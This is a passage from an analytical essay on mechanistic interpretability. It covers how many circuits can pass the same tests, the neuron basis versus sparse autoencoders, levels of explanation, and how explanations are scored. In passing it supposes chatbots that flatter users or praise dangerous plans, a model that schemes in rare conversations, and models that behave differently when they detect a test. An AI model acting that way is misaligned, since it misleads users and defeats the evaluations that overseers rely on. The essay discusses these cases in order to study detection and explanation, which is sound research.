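A network that adds three numbers by computing *x* + *y* and then adding *z* shows why these are enough. Suppose someone wrongly proposes that it first computes T = *y* + *z*. Because every input produces a different pattern of activations, a complicated enough transformation of the activations can itself recover all three numbers, calculate T, and put T in a separate coordinate.

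In one such test, the network runs on 1, 2 and 3, but with the value of T swapped in from a run on 4, 5 and 6, which is 11. The wrong algorithm predicts 1 + 11 = 12. The proposal passes if the transformation converts the swapped coordinates back into any pattern that makes the network output 12, and by assumption there is one. The proposal can pass every such test even though the network never adds *y* and *z*, because the researcher's transformation does that sum.

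The experiments are just as much of a problem for causal abstraction. Sutter and colleagues used a task in which a language model has to complete a sentence like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. With a flexible enough transformation, they got an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on models with random weights, which had not learned anything. They also aligned the algorithm for this task with small trained models that cannot do it.

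Limiting the transformation to linear functions, such as rotations, avoids this result. A rotation can only form weighted combinations of the activations, so it cannot perform an arbitrary calculation for the network. If swapping a coordinate found this way has the predicted effect, the network itself must have done most of the computing. This objection applies less to the addition network from the previous section because its explanation locates the sines and cosines along ten fixed directions.

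Allowing only linear transformations assumes that networks represent variables linearly, but there is evidence that they represent some concepts in other ways. Researchers who impose this restriction may therefore miss a real mechanism, but if they allow any transformation, they can find mechanisms that don't exist. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance these risks. However, they found that as training progressed, simpler transformations were enough for a perfect score. This suggests that researchers should report how complex a transformation they needed, and whether the same kind of transformation works equally well on an untrained network.

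### Two ways to add on a circle

A single network can have several explanations, and different networks can also learn different algorithms for the same task. On the second point, Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Zhong and others that compared two methods of modular addition, called the clock and the pizza.

In the clock method, which Nanda and colleagues found, the network multiplies sines and cosines to add two angles. In the pizza method, the network averages the two points instead. On the circle with frequency 14, the number 50 has coordinates (0.341, 0.940) and 80 has coordinates (0.849, −0.528). Their midpoint, (0.595, 0.206), is at an angle of 19.1°. Doubling this gives 38.2°, the angle for the correct answer, 17.

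This works because the midpoint always lies on the line through the centre at half the sum of the two angles. It may be on either side of the centre, but doubling the angle gives the same result in both cases. Unlike the clock method, the pizza method is weak when two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle, because the midpoint is then close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. A network that uses the pizza method should therefore give weaker scores for those pairs on that circle.

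Evidence can distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm, so each network could still have one correct explanation. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that the differences between networks disappear in a more abstract description.

### Which parts should an explanation use?

A mechanistic explanation also depends on what counts as a part. Neurons are the obvious choice, but many seem to respond to unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons represents unrelated concepts with overlapping combinations of neurons.

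To unpack these combinations, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary, and each direction is a candidate feature. Its training loss has two terms:

loss = error in reconstructing the activations + penalty for using many features

Neither term measures whether the original model uses these directions. Different dictionaries can achieve a similar loss, and the random seed partly determines which one training finds. Barez and colleagues list this instability across seeds among the known failures of sparse autoencoders. A larger dictionary also often splits a feature into several narrower ones, and Williams and colleagues point out that researchers have no principled basis for choosing between the coarse and fine versions. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About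 Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that teams mapping the same model got different results, and that a feature they had labelled "God" could activate on any vaguely awe-inspiring text.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers should go back to studying neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to popularise the idea of superposition. The most famous polysemantic neuron, in an image classifier, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a pointed shape. It also responds to pool tables but not to a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

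Cammarata attributes most cases of apparent polysemanticity to neurons coming to detect related things as they learn. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimated that about 90% of poles have one main function and about 7% have two related functions.

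Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on what counts as one job. An earlier project that Cammarata started at OpenAI rated only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL as interpretable, but Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Cammarata's newer estimate for GPT-2 XL itself is a closer comparison, and Hindustan Times gives it as about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. That is still a big increase, although the tools and the standard also changed. Neel Nanda thinks the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

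Other researchers have since tested neurons in ways that rely less on whether a label sounds like one concept. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons in a related Qwen model. Given a description, another model could predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in most of the Qwen model's neurons, its loss rose by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

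In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what those neurons add to a model's output. One neuron activates on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on another about the author of a Gospel. It contributes "John" both times, for John the Ripper and John the evangelist, which connects two prompts that otherwise seem unrelated. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention "John". Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

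That finding is compatible with a neuron contributing different concepts in different contexts. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* argues that neurons contribute to several features in ways that depend on context, which makes it hard to read a network's weights like a computer program. So the two sides may disagree less about what a neuron does in a particular context than about whether one description of it can cover every context.

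Returning to neurons would make explanations less arbitrary in one respect. A network's neurons are fixed once training ends, so two teams that study them are studying the same parts. Researchers may lose little by doing this, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a description as the features of sparse autoencoders. But explanations still wouldn't be unique. Méloux and colleagues used neurons as the parts of their XOR networks and still found 85 circuits and thousands of interpretations. Nanda's worry, as Hindustan Times reports it, is also about combinations. A neuron with a clear meaning of its own could play an unexpected role when it fires together with another, and it would be hard to guarantee that researchers had found every such role.

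### Choosing the simplest circuit

If many circuits pass the same tests, researchers could prefer the smallest, but simplicity did not pick out a single explanation in the experiments by Méloux and colleagues. Scientists often use simplicity to choose between theories, and a small circuit is easier to understand. However, Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss a completely different explanation.

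Finding the smallest circuit is difficult. A network with *n* parts has 2ⁿ possible subsets of parts. With 30 parts that is about a billion, and with 300 it is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to check. In 2024, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham used complexity theory to study whether better methods could avoid checking so many subsets. They found that better methods could not do so for many versions of the circuit-finding problem, and that some versions stayed hard even when an approximate answer would do.

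Results like these usually depend on the conjecture that P ≠ NP, roughly that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. They rule out a method guaranteed to find the right circuit in every possible network within a reasonable time, but they do not show that the networks people train are among the hard cases. Training might produce orderly networks in which good circuits are easy to find, and developers can help by training models with fewer connections. Researchers use shortcuts, such as scoring each component separately, that can find useful circuits but do not guarantee that they are the smallest.

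The complexity results are also compatible with there being a unique answer, just as a combination lock has one solution however long it takes to find. But they undermine the proposal to define the correct explanation as the smallest circuit, because in a large model researchers might have no way of telling whether they had found it.

### Stating the assumptions in advance

A more promising response is to decide beforehand what the evidence could establish. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) want researchers to specify the quantity they are trying to find, the interventions they will use, and the equivalence class, which is the set of hypotheses that those interventions cannot distinguish. In the soup shop example, this class contains every pair of prices that adds up to £6.

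They illustrate this with a model that refuses harmful requests. If some activations at a layer correlate with refusal, researchers can say that refusal is detectable there. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they can say that the intervention affects refusal under the conditions they tested. Neither result shows that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that it will work the same way when someone tries a new way around it.

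Joshi and colleagues apply the same standard to sparse autoencoders. A trained autoencoder shows that a sparse description reconstructs the activations well, but not that its features are the only ones possible. Plausible labels for the features don't show this either, because automated label scoring can give high scores even to random structure.

Extra assumptions and better data can shrink the equivalence class. Joshi and colleagues describe an autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts that differ in some concepts. If its assumptions hold, it provably recovers the concepts that vary, apart from their order and scale. It can separate sentiment from topic if the texts sometimes change one without the other. If the two always change together, more data of that kind will not separate them.

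This restores only partial uniqueness, and only if the assumptions are true of the model. For example, limiting causal abstraction to linear transformations helps only if the network represents the relevant variables linearly. But full uniqueness may be unnecessary. If every explanation that passes the tests implies that disabling a certain component will reduce a chatbot's flattery, a developer can act on that without knowing which explanation is correct. The developer needs another experiment if those explanations differ on whether the chatbot is scheming.

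## Reductionism and the right level of description

Two correct explanations of a behaviour can differ in how much detail they give. One explanation of a chatbot's flattery might list the weights involved, another might describe a circuit, and another might say that the chatbot is trying to please people. Reductionists favour the more detailed ones. But arguments about reductionism often run together three different claims:

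- A model consists of nothing but arithmetic on its weights and inputs.
- Anyone with the weights and inputs could, in principle, derive everything the model does.
- That derivation is the best explanation of what the model does.

The claim about what a model consists of is true of any neural network. The claim about derivation is also true, and for a single reply it holds in practice, because the computer carries out the derivation whenever the chatbot answers. If the software picks tokens at random, the derivation also needs the random numbers. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about training in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. Researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient, so nothing about the process is hidden, and the obstacle to a theory is complexity.

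A chatbot's weights aren't enough to derive a general tendency, such as how often it flatters people, because that also depends on what people write to it. Lugg notes in *Putnam on reductionism* that nobody can work out the pressure of a gas from its molecules alone, since it also depends on the container, but physicists still say that the theory of gases reduces to the theory of molecules. Likewise, needing to know about the users doesn't make flattery something more than the model's arithmetic.

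The derivation is still not a good explanation. Suppose the soup seller received a printout of the billions of multiplications that led to "brilliant". The printout would prove that the model had to give that word a high probability, but it would not show whether the model would have praised a plan to sell candles or been more careful with a user who sounded doubtful. To find out, someone would have to change the message and run the model again, and they would describe the result in terms of candles and doubt, not weights.

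### Square pegs and round holes

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a classic argument of this kind in the 1970s, using a rigid cube and a board with two holes. *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (Sober, 1999) gives the measurements. One hole is a square 1 inch on each side, and the other is a circle 1 inch across. The cube, which measures 15/16 of an inch on each side, goes through the square hole but not the round one, because the diagonal of its face is about 1.33 inches.

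Someone could in principle deduce the same result from a description of every particle in the peg and the board. According to Lugg, Putnam argued that such a description could entail the result without explaining it, because an explanation should bring out the relevant features rather than bury them.

Putnam also valued the geometrical explanation for its generality, since it works whatever the peg is made of. Philosophers call a property multiply realisable if different physical arrangements can produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the example of pain, which many philosophers think could occur in creatures with very different bodies. Another example is software, which can run on different hardware. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people who think of the mind as software have used this to argue that explanations in cognitive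 science will not reduce to explanations about neurons.

Similarly, two neural networks could add numbers modulo 113 by the clock method while using different neurons and even different frequencies. A list of one network's weights would hide what the two have in common.

Sober thinks Putnam's argument goes too far. A particle-by-particle account of the peg tells most people more than they want to know, but it still explains why the peg fits. Saying that the peg fits because it is green, however, would be a mistake. In Sober's view, the choice between a broad explanation and a detailed one is a matter of taste.

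Sober also gives a case in which the detail is useful. Suppose cigarette smoke always contains one of two carcinogens, and one is more dangerous than the other. The risk from smoking is then a weighted average of two different risks. The same could be true of chatbots. Imagine that every chatbot trained on user ratings develops either mechanism A or mechanism B. Chatbots with A praise dangerous plans 30% of the time, and those with B do so 5% of the time. If 80% of the chatbots have A, the overall rate is:

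(0.8 × 30%) + (0.2 × 5%) = 25%

"Chatbots trained on user ratings praise dangerous plans 25% of the time" is true of the group but wrong about every chatbot in it. A company about to release one of them would want to know which mechanism it has, so the most general explanation is not always the best. (The philosopher Ross replies to Sober that multiple realisability still causes trouble for reductive explanation, because it is related to a kind of causal complexity that is common in biology.)

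High-level explanations can also be defended without appealing to generality. Haug, in *Abstraction, Multiple Realizability, and the Explanatory Value of Omitting Irrelevant Details*, describes someone who breaks a wine glass by loudly shouting the word "shatter". The pitch and loudness of the shout explain why the glass broke, and adding the word's meaning would make the explanation worse. Similarly, the peg's fit depends on lengths and rigidity, not on the kinds of bonds between its atoms. This would be true even if pegs could only be made from one material.

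Haug's argument is helpful for AI because researchers often study just one model. They can improve an explanation of that model by leaving out most of its weights, whether or not any other model works the same way.

### Why small details can stop mattering

In his 1972 essay *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that scientists could therefore start from those laws and reconstruct the universe. He attributed this to the "twin difficulties of scale and complexity".

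Neural networks are unusual because researchers can run their "laws", the network's arithmetic, forward exactly for one input at a time. Anderson's difficulty still applies to general questions. Nobody can run a chatbot on every possible conversation, so knowing the arithmetic is not enough to know when the chatbot flatters people.

Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, ask why small details so often don't affect large-scale behaviour. A minimal model is a drastically simplified model that reproduces a large-scale pattern. For example, physicists can simulate fluid flow using identical points that hop around a grid and bounce off each other, although real fluids contain nothing like this. Batterman and Rice argue that such a model explains real fluids because we can explain why the details that distinguish them don't affect how they flow. The points and the fluids belong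 to the same universality class, which *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* defines as a set of systems that behave similarly despite physical differences.

Lange (2015) objects in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"* that this view doesn't account for the direction of the explanation. If the hopping points explain water because both belong to the same class, it is unclear why water doesn't explain the hopping points. Lange also thinks the view may be no different from the more ordinary one that a model explains something by sharing its relevant features. *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* (2018) argues that the mathematical method Batterman and Rice rely on can't show by itself why the other features are irrelevant.

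Their question is still worth asking about AI. Researchers often study small networks hoping to learn about large ones. The two could behave alike by coincidence, so researchers need a reason to think that size doesn't affect the behaviour they are studying.

Mechanists can accept most of these arguments, because good mechanistic explanations also leave things out. Arnon Levy and William Bechtel argue that biologists often explain a mechanism by describing how its parts are organised, omitting most details of the parts themselves. Craver's view is similar. *Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors* counts Craver among those who allow a model to distort some features, as long as it is accurate about the causes that make a difference.

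The explanation of modular addition fits this description because it doesn't list the weights and leaves out the 79 neurons that did not closely follow a simple formula. An explanation can therefore be mechanistic even when it is far above the lowest level.

### Studying AI from the top down

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think that searching for neurons and circuits still means studying models at too low a level. Their first premise is that AI models are complex systems, which have huge numbers of weakly connected components and properties that a few of those components would not have. They observe that scientists usually study such systems at a higher level. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule in the atmosphere, for instance, and few psychologists try to measure how much each neuron contributes to a thought.

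They also argue that an explanation of a large model can't be both detailed and short enough to understand. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, and a person can keep roughly a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could probably have built a much smaller model. A summary can cover the main patterns, but it will leave out the edge cases, where the risks often are.

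Their last argument is that mechanistic interpretability has a poor record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months studying Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They found components that seemed to be involved in one task, but these performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders later did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and DeepMind made them a lower priority.

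Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which identifies patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them. They say they have used it to make models more honest and harder to attack. They also point out that models often behave much as before when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that individual components matter less than how they are organised.

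The comparison with weather is weaker than it looks, because forecasting also relies on a mechanism, only with larger parts. Forecasters' computer models divide the atmosphere into blocks, rather than following molecules, and calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. Biologists who explain a nerve cell by its proteins and ions also stop well above the subatomic level. Complexity is a reason to look for larger parts, which mechanists can do too.

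The argument about length is strong against anyone who hopes to explain a whole model in a paragraph, but much weaker against explanations of particular behaviours. For example, a few sentences were enough for a researcher to rebuild the curve detector. Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that a short explanation suggests a simpler program could do the same job. One line of code can add modulo 113, as the addition network does, but that doesn't make the explanation of the network wrong.

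Edge cases are a problem for top-down explanations as well. "This chatbot is generally honest" leaves out even more than a description of a circuit does, and it doesn't help predict which strange prompts will make the chatbot lie.

The poor record is a fair warning, and the Chinchilla study shows how narrow a circuit explanation can be. However, the list of failures includes saliency maps, which highlight pixels and are the kind of method Olah wanted to distinguish from the study of circuits. The list also ends in May 2025, before OpenAI's work on sparse models and the recent return to neurons.

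Representation engineering may not be an alternative to mechanistic interpretability. It examines a model's activations and intervenes on them, so it would count as mechanistic under Barez and colleagues' definition. One commenter on the article described a study of a small language model in which 13 of 15 features had almost no effect when removed, while some groups of features that activated together had two to seven times the effect of the best single feature. The commenter had used sparse autoencoders, a bottom-up tool, to find the kind of larger pattern that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend looking for. Another commenter worried that representation engineering relies on concepts having fixed directions, which they may not have when the context is ambiguous.

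### The same algorithm with different parts

If larger units are a better basis for explanation, they should stay the same while smaller ones change. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with 154 saved checkpoints each. They looked for circuits in models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, over 300 billion tokens of training. One task, which Sutter and colleagues also used, was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

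They found that a model with 160 million parameters does this in three steps, using attention heads, which are components that move information between tokens:

1. Some heads register that "John" has appeared twice.
2. Other heads use this information to direct attention away from "John".
3. A last group of heads copies "Mary" to the output, while another group makes the repeated name less likely.

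The heads that play these roles change during training. Head (4,6) started copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. In a circuit for a different task, the main head for finding the next item in a sequence lost that role late in training, just as another head took it over. The model's performance stayed about the same.

Tigges and colleagues then checked whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. For each step, they disabled the relevant heads and compared the effect with that of disabling everything that could have influenced the step. The heads they had identified generally accounted for more than half of the total effect, and for more than 70% in the final step. These figures did not shift dramatically when heads changed roles. They were also high in the larger models, although these used an additional type of head to detect the repeated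 name.

Biderman and colleagues conclude that "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" would be the wrong level of description. This is right if we want to know how Pythia models predict indirect objects in general. An explanation that relied on head (4,6) would hold for less than a tenth of the training run, while "some heads copy the name that appeared only once" would hold from the time the circuit formed. But head (4,6) is part of the explanation for why the checkpoint at 10 billion tokens gave a particular answer.

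Tigges and colleagues tracked attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, so the conclusion about single neurons is an inference. They tested whether the algorithm stayed the same for only one simple task in one family of models, and they expect that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms. The algorithm that stayed the same is also still a mechanism. The results favour identifying its parts by their roles instead of their locations, which is compatible with most work on circuits.

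A component's location in one model is an especially poor guide to its location in another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, notes that an attention head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so two models with the same design and data may use different heads for the same job. Trott studied heads that attend to the previous token in four Pythia models, each trained with nine random seeds. These heads tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Across all the models, a single curve based on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in how strongly the top heads attended to the previous token. The positions of these heads varied much more. Trott measured only where the heads attend, which does not establish what they do for the model.

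Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn frequent tasks before rare ones. Every Pythia model trains on the same data, so this would explain why models of different sizes learn the same things at similar times. Although it is a hypothesis, it is the kind of reason Batterman and Rice ask for, because it would show why size makes so little difference.

Moving to a higher level of description doesn't guarantee stability. *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity* reports that versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with different seeds, data orders or data subsets produce different outputs, though these become more alike as training continues. Biderman and colleagues also cite cases in which high-level mechanisms vary widely between models, causing them to behave differently on edge cases.

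### Beliefs, goals and personas

The highest level of description in common use is psychological. People say that a chatbot thinks the soup plan will work, that it wants to please its users, or that it is playing a supportive friend. These explanations can predict behavior in many other conversations. A chatbot with the goal of pleasing people should praise poems as well as business plans, agree with users who hold opposite opinions, and back down when someone objects. A trace of the computation behind one reply about soup would not predict any of these behaviors.

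*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* borrows three levels from cognitive science, first proposed by the neuroscientist David Marr: computational (what a system does and why), algorithmic (the steps) and implementational (the parts that carry out the steps). Our addition network computes sums modulo 113 (computational) by combining angles on circles (algorithmic), using particular neurons and weights (implementational). An explanation that cites a goal is closest to the computational level, because it is about what the behaviour achieves.

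One can also compare levels of description to different sciences. Simon and colleagues liken mechanistic interpretability to biology. They liken learning mechanics, the mathematical theory of training that they hope for, to physics. Explanations by beliefs and goals would then be the psychology of AI. Psychologists don't have to wait for physicists to finish describing the brain. But they can take it for granted that people have beliefs and goals, whereas someone who explains a chatbot this way has to show that those terms apply to it.

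Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that current evidence for these labels is fragile. To find beliefs, researchers often train a probe, a small separate network, to predict from a model's activations whether a sentence is true. One probe worked on affirmative sentences but failed on negated ones, so it had not found a general representation of truth. Later probes have done better, but even a successful probe could be detecting whether a claim is reasonable or widely believed, which usually correlates with whether it is true.

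People can accept something for practical purposes without believing it, as a lawyer might accept a client's story. Friedman and Duede say that beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. They doubt that probes can distinguish belief from acceptance.

Tests of behaviour might show whether the chatbot believes the soup plan is brilliant. Researchers could say that the plan is a stranger's, ask whether a bank should lend money for it, or add evidence that soup leaks in the post. If the chatbot's verdict depends on who is asking and not on the evidence, "it believes the plan is good" is a bad explanation of its praise.

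Friedman and Duede want researchers to test psychological labels severely, in situations where a wrong label would be likely to fail. They suggest varying a model's training, instructions, prompts and tools, and how much of the conversation it can see. They take inspiration from research on fish that sense their surroundings with electric fields. Researchers had been applying electrical signals to the whole fish. When they watched the fish hunt, they realised that signals from prey affect only a small area of the body. They then imitated these local signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

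Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, are more optimistic about evidence from inside models. They discuss a feature in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet that activates for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and for pictures of it. The feature activates most strongly only when the bridge is present. When researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum, the model generated statements that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the feature plays a causal role and works like a human concept in several ways.

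An activation so far outside the normal range would violate Craver's matching condition. The experiment shows that the feature can affect what the model says, but it is weaker evidence about what the feature does in ordinary conversations. The variety of inputs that activate the feature is better evidence that it works like a concept. But having a concept requires less than having a goal, so if researchers found a feature for the user's pride, they would still need to show that the chatbot was trying to please anyone.

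Friedman and Duede acknowledge that behavioural tests are limited too, because some models may change their behaviour when they detect a test. Researchers would then also need evidence from inside the model, as in Gao's example of scheming.

### How to choose a level

These arguments suggest that researchers should choose the level at which changing the cited cause changes the behaviour but changing finer details does not. Putnam approvingly quoted Alan Garfinkel's similar remark that a good explanation is "invariant under small perturbations of the assumptions".

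| Behaviour | Changing the cited cause | Changing finer detail |
|---|---|---|
| The peg doesn't fit the round hole | Shrink its sides to 0.7 inches, and it fits | Make it from steel instead of wood, and it still doesn't fit |
| A Pythia model answers "Mary" | Disable the heads that copy names, and performance falls | Let different heads take over the copying, and performance stays about the same |

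The test's result depends on what is being explained. In the imaginary case of the two flattery mechanisms, "users' ratings rewarded praise" may be detailed enough to explain why all the chatbots flatter people. It is too coarse to explain why one of them praises dangerous plans so often, because replacing mechanism A with mechanism B would reduce the rate from 30% to 5%. Explaining that difference requires a lower-level description that distinguishes the two mechanisms.

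Passing the test doesn't mean that the finer details have no causal effect. Sober points out that nobody can change the peg's shape while leaving all of its particles as they were. The particles still stop the peg from going through the hole, but someone who wants to know which other pegs will fit can ignore the particles.

The test also depends on the range of situations and internal changes that researchers try. Suppose someone explains a chatbot's good behaviour by its goal of being helpful, and the explanation holds up across thousands of prompts and several retrained versions. If one version is scheming, its internal details might make no difference to its behaviour in any of those situations but a great deal of difference in a new one, where the explanation could fail.

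## Quantitative explanation and what its numbers measure

Researchers who test an explanation, whatever its level of description, usually report the result as a number. Numbers have three different uses in explanations of AI models:

- scoring how well an explanation fits a model ("this circuit recovers 95% of the loss")
- using an explanation to guarantee or estimate how well a model performs ("this model gives the right answer on at least 95% of all inputs")
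- stating a law that predicts something measurable ("ten times as much computing lowers the loss by 11%").

A developer could act on the 95% guarantee without knowing anything else about the explanation, but it is much harder to say what follows from the 95% score.

### Loss recovered

A common way to score an explanation is to put it in place of the part of the model it describes. To score a sparse autoencoder, for example, researchers replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them and let the rest of the model run as usual. They then compare the resulting loss with the loss of the original model and with the loss after they ablate (remove) the layer's activations altogether:

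loss recovered = (ablated loss − loss with the explanation) ÷ (ablated loss − original loss)

Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 originally, 7.0 after ablation, and 3.2 with the explanation substituted in. The loss recovered is (7.0 − 3.2) ÷ (7.0 − 3.0), or 95%. A score of 100% means the substitution does not raise the average loss, and 0% means it is no better than ablation.

The explanation adds 0.2 to the loss whichever ablation is used, but its score depends on how much damage the ablation does. It would score 90% if a gentler ablation raised the loss only to 5.0, and 97.5% if a harsher one raised it to 11.0.

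One way to judge whether 0.2 is a lot is to ask how much training it is worth. The loss of language models falls slowly as developers spend more computing power on training. Suppose it is proportional to compute^(−0.05), where compute is the total amount of calculation used in training. The model with a loss of 3.0 then needed more compute than one with a loss of 3.2 by a factor of:

(3.2 ÷ 3.0)^(1 ÷ 0.05) = (3.2 ÷ 3.0)^20 ≈ 3.6

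So substituting the explanation makes the model about as good as one trained with little more than a quarter of the compute. This result is sensitive to the exponent. With an exponent of 0.1, the equivalent reduction in compute would be a factor of 1.9. Even so, an explanation of "95%" of a model may actually explain a noticeably weaker model, and the missing 5% may include the abilities that made the better model worth training.

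An average also doesn't show where the errors are. An increase of 0.2 in average loss could be spread evenly over all tokens, or it could come from an increase of 2.0 on one token in ten, which would cut the probability of the right token there to about a seventh of its previous value. If a chatbot schemes in one conversation in a million, an explanation that leaves out the scheming would score almost the same as one that includes it.

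Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the company's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and used this kind of score, the loss recovered at a given level of sparsity, to measure progress. Some new designs improved the score, but the researchers did not know how to interpret the improvement. Zero error would have been excellent, though they thought it unrealistic, and nobody could say what a smaller error implied about an autoencoder's usefulness.

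The team now thinks it learned more from trying the autoencoders on concrete tasks. For instance, it had expected classifiers built from a few interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar kinds of data, and they mostly did not. The team could not have learned this from reconstruction error. A lower error means a closer fit, so the score is useful for comparing two autoencoders of the same kind on the same model, but the team had no way to draw other conclusions from it.

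### Causal scrubbing

Many explanations are hypotheses in words, such as "these neurons hold the sum of the first two numbers", which researchers cannot test by inserting them directly into a network. Lawrence Chan and others proposed causal scrubbing in 2022 as a way to score such hypotheses. If a hypothesis is right about what information some activations carry, replacing them with activations from any other input for which that information is the same should not hurt the network's performance.

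Take the network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, and the hypothesis that it first computes S = *x* + *y* and then adds *z*. The test goes as follows:

1. Specify which activations carry S and which carry *z*. According to the hypothesis, no others matter.
2. Choose an input, say 1, 2 and 3, so that S is 3.
3. Replace the activations for S with those from a random input that has the same S, such as 0, 3 and 8.
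4. Replace the activations for *z* with those from a random input that has the same *z*, such as 9, 4 and 3.
5. Replace all the other activations with those from unrelated inputs.
6. Measure the loss on the output, which should still be 6.
7. Repeat this for many inputs and convert the average loss into a loss recovered. The baseline is the loss when every activation comes from an unrelated input.

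If the network also uses *x* separately, step 3 will disturb its answer, because *x* has changed from 1 to 0. For a hypothesis with several stages, researchers start at the output and work backwards, making the same kind of replacement at each stage.

In an interchange intervention, the standard test of causal abstraction, researchers change S and check that the output changes as predicted. In causal scrubbing, they keep S the same, change everything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, and check that the output does not change. This makes causal scrubbing good at exposing hypotheses that leave something out.

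This measure is poor at exposing hypotheses that leave nothing out. Under the hypothesis that every detail of every activation matters, nothing can be replaced, so the model runs as normal and the hypothesis scores 100%, even though it is as complicated as the network. A good measure would have to account for how much an explanation simplifies the model as well as how well it fits.

### Compact proofs

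In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured both by turning explanations into mathematical proofs. They trained 151 very small transformers, each with a different seed, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs.

Gross and colleagues examined one model closely and then confirmed that the others work the same way. An attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. If the input includes 20 and 21, for example, 21 influences the answer far more than 20 does.

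Each proof consists of a program that calculates a figure from a model's weights and an argument that this figure never exceeds the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations its program performs. A program that always returns 0% gives a very short proof, but the guarantee is useless. A program that runs the model on every input gives the exact accuracy, but takes about 140 trillion operations, and this approach quickly becomes impossible for larger models.

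Understanding the model makes shorter proofs possible. Because the head takes a weighted average, Gross and colleagues could prove that if the model handles certain simple inputs correctly, with at most three different numbers, it must also handle the related inputs with four. They also knew that the order of the numbers hardly matters, so the program could assume the worst order instead of trying every one. The table gives the average guarantee for four of their 102 types of proof.

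| What the proof relies on | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation, every input checked | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The model's division into parts, and which parts matter | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The whole explanation, with a cruder way of adding up errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The guarantee falls because a proof has to allow for the worst possible effect of anything the explanation leaves out. The shortest proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of each number. This is nearly true, because the size component is about 620 times as strong as the next, but the other components are not zero. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be higher for models in which size dominated more strongly, so a more faithful explanation tended to give a better guarantee for the same amount of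 calculation.

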